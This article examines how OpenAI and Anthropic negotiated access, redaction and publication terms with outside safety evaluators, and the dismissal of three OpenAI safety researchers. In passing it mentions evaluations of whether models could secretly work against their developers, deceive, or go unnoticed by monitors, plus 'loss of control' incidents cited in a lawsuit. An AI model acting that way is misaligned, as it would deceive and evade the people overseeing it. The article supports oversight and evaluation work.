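OpenAI set out its own principles on September 22. It wanted labs and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, assessors to control their findings, and labs to protect sensitive information. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, it also asked for time to fix problems before assessors published them. The delay is sensible when the problem is a security hole that an attacker could use. But a company with 60 days to fix a fault could release the model on day 30, before its customers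 have heard about it.

In a letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, evaluators published their own minimum conditions: independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. Labs and evaluators both said in September that evaluators should control their findings, but they had not agreed on who would decide what counted as a secret.

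### Who controls the report

In mid-October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Two people familiar with the talks said both companies wanted strict editorial control as late as October 5. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. The two sides had discussed having lab employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time.

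Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new firms. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, but that it would redact confidential information and evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

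These replies are more consistent with the report than they seem. A right to approve a new firm's report is editorial control, even if temporary. A right to redact confidential information could also amount to control if the company alone decided what was confidential. But the sources were anonymous, and one said Anthropic's position had already begun to change by October 8.

On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had started to give METR employee-like access. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Instead, it would let evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and about as much access as Anthropic's risk assessment teams have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside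 Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They could not see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture.

Anthropic said it could not veto METR's findings. It could require narrow redactions, which METR could criticise in public without revealing what was missing. Anthropic was also developing three levels of access:

| Level | What evaluators see | What they can publish |
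|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their own report, with redactions they can challenge publicly |
| Third | About what an employee sees | Similar to the second level |

METR was at the third level. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, was at the first, reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's latest risk report. Anthropic said its partnerships with evaluators other than METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and weaker rights to publish. The other evaluators included Faculty, which Anthropic had announced a month earlier as its first embedded evaluator.

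Anthropic has a good reason to start new evaluators at a lower level. It had worked with METR on several earlier reviews and had some evidence that METR could keep a secret. But a new evaluator then has to earn its independence from the company it is judging. If Faculty writes a harsh first report, Anthropic can refuse to approve it and leave Faculty at the lower level. An evaluator that wants to move up might be gentle at first, and the public would have no way of knowing. Anthropic could reduce this worry by publishing in advance what an evaluator must do to reach the next level.

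### Three dismissals

Around the end of September, OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety: Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face inquiry, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the attack. Wang managed programmes for the safety team.

Korbak said OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it had dismissed him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. Balesni said he was told that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang, who was also dismissed, said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said the company had given her access to the inbox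 for her work and had not removed that access when she asked.

On October 8 they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leaders. They warned that the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak, and feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside auditors less access. Balesni later wrote that in his last week he had seen auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. According to thezvi, Balesni had asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?", since Altman had already promised employee-like access.

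OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", the Associated Press (2026) reported. The company said all three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo that OpenAI shared with reporters, a research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the employees' letter, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

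OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three mishandled, which rules they broke, or whether it had kept other employees who did the same. Without these facts, outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Both could be partly true. Someone whose job is to explain internal data to an evaluator can easily share more than a rule allows, and a manager who dislikes the evaluation could then choose to enforce the rule.

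Even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, they may discourage other employees from speaking openly to evaluators. Researchers know that three colleagues lost their jobs over their handling of information, at least one reportedly for how he talked to an evaluator, but they don't know what those colleagues did wrong, so it is safest for them to say very little. OpenAI could help by giving staff a written list of what they may tell evaluators and by asking someone independent to review the three cases.

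The episode also suggests that developers don't always resist oversight. Korbak and Balesni helped outsiders examine their own employer, and METR thanked OpenAI researchers in its report for being forthcoming. The people who limited access seem to have been those responsible for protecting the company's secrets and legal position.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On November 16, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

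**Apollo Research**, which studies whether AI systems deceive people, will send a team of six for four months to test whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers, and whether the company would notice. The team has to assess four claims: that training did not reward such behaviour, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not tried it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it.

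METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this assessment was narrower than METR had proposed. The two have agreed only provisionally on a broader test of the monitoring system.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks from early December examining OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults. Under the terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

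**Goodfire**, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some. Thezvi cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and he thinks Goodfire's role looks more like contract work than assessment.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access, and critics say the same of the other agreements. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale. She said that only two of the organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages on Slack. The table compares the November terms with what the companies said in September.

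| | What the September statements implied | What OpenAI agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Permanent, in Anthropic's pledge, which Altman said he would match | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce, with a longer second visit planned |
| Material | What an employee doing similar work can see | A set scope for each organisation, such as one training run or a handful of models |
| Conversations | Direct contact with staff | For Apollo, staff on an approved list; it must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone else |
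| Internal messages | Access, if evaluators are treated like employees | No access to Slack, according to Von Arx |
| Safety commitments | Evaluators check whether the company keeps them, in Anthropic's description | Not the main task of any of the four, according to thezvi |
| Publication | Evaluators control their findings | They write the reports, but OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

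A few of the criticisms are unfair. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who comes in, but it also chooses its own employees and has good reason to check people who will see its secrets. Assessors can't read everything, but neither can most employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to others, but that is much weaker than a right to speak to them. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so the magazine is not a neutral critic, but the agreements largely support its main point that the terms fall short of the pledge.

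### Attestation and secrets

Under an unusual rule in the agreement, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information ("attestation") or Apollo can establish it independently.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a safety monitor was switched off for two weeks in October. If Apollo finds the gap in the monitor's records, it can publish that. Without access to those records, it must ask OpenAI to confirm the story. OpenAI might refuse because the engineer was mistaken, or because the story is true and embarrassing. Apollo can then say that OpenAI declined to give an attestation and explain how this limits its conclusions, but readers won't learn about the monitor.

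The rule is useful because a remark made over lunch can be wrong, and publishing a false one could do OpenAI a lot of harm. A fairer version would give the company a deadline to show that the remark was false. If it could not, Apollo could publish the remark as unconfirmed.

The approved list is harder to defend. It keeps evaluators away from people whose work has nothing to do with the assessment, which saves time and protects secrets. But the person who knows about an unexpected problem may well not be on the list, because whoever drew it up didn't expect the problem. If that person contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before the two can discuss anything important. Few employees are likely to make contact after the dismissals in September.

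Trade secrets are a serious reason for some limits. Details of how a company trains its models may be worth billions of dollars to a rival, and evaluators often work for several labs. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. But a training method can also cause a model to misbehave, so the most valuable secret may also be the most important finding. Apollo's terms partly address this by barring OpenAI from asking for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Someone both sides trust could read the redacted passages and say publicly whether each redaction was necessary.

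But secrecy can't fully explain the November terms. Anthropic has similar secrets, and a month earlier it had given METR far wider access. OpenAI may have trusted evaluators less after its quarrel with the three researchers. It may also have been more worried about the law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California sued the company around the same time over 80 incidents that the state's attorney general said showed a "loss of control". A lawyer who expects a trial would probably want fewer outsiders reading internal messages, which is understandable but protects the company rather than the public.

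OpenAI also defended the limits by saying that there were no standards for embedded evaluation, and Anthropic had said the same in September. Nobody has agreed on a standard, but several drafts exist. Transluce will document its conditions using one from the AI Evaluator Forum, and METR published a proposal in October. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) recounts that AVERI, an auditing institute run by a former OpenAI policy researcher, had described four levels of assurance in January. The labs could have adopted any of these. Without an agreed standard, evaluators have to negotiate terms with the labs, which have most of the bargaining power because they control access. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

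This pattern is familiar from other disputes about AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) examines 43 cases in which people made demands of companies or public bodies that built or used AI systems. It identifies six common responses: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting people's ability to complain, justifying the system, avoiding scrutiny, and making strategic concessions or delaying. Success was often partial or reversible, and the paper advises campaigners to keep up the pressure after winning a promise, because putting it into practice is a separate stage.

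OpenAI's conduct after September fits this advice well, since it made a broad promise under pressure and then agreed to something narrower. But calling the November agreements a "strategic concession" assumes a motive that nobody outside the company can observe. A company that sincerely wanted to open up might also begin with short pilots. Pi and colleagues chose cases in which somebody was already fighting the institution, so their work doesn't show how often companies simply do what critics ask. A better test of OpenAI's motives will come in early 2027, when Transluce is due to return for about eight weeks with broader access. If OpenAI wanted only to quiet its critics, it will have little reason to widen the access once they have lost interest.

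### Who can act on a finding

The agreements the companies have described give evaluators information, but none lets an evaluator block a release. The companies still bargained hard over the terms, because customers, investors, courts and legislators may act on what an evaluator publishes. Theories that explain resistance to oversight as a reaction to losing power predict this bargaining.

The most promising part of the November agreements is that Transluce will give its complete, unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, including what it can't publish about internal-only models. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions directly to the committee. The directors otherwise rely mostly on the company's own leaders for information, so the report gives them a second source. Its effect depends on whether they are prepared to use their power to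 reverse a release, and the public may never find out what they read.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and several AI executives signed in late September, changes very little by itself. Independent evaluation is one of its four measures, but the one-page text has no details on how evaluators should do their work, and no court can enforce it. These gaps also make the accord easy to satisfy. OpenAI presented its November agreements as supporting its commitments under the accord and, as thezvi noticed, did not mention Altman's more demanding pledge.

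State law could change more, because a company can't withdraw from it when bargaining gets difficult. California's 2025 transparency law already requires the largest developers to disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model, but doesn't require them to use any. Under transparency rules, such as those in the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, the public learns what a lab has chosen to do. The California bill that OpenAI backed concerns independent audits. If a law required audits, a lab could no longer choose whether to let an auditor in, and the law could also set who picks the auditor and what the auditor may see. The company would still decide whether to release a model, unless the law also required the auditor's approval.
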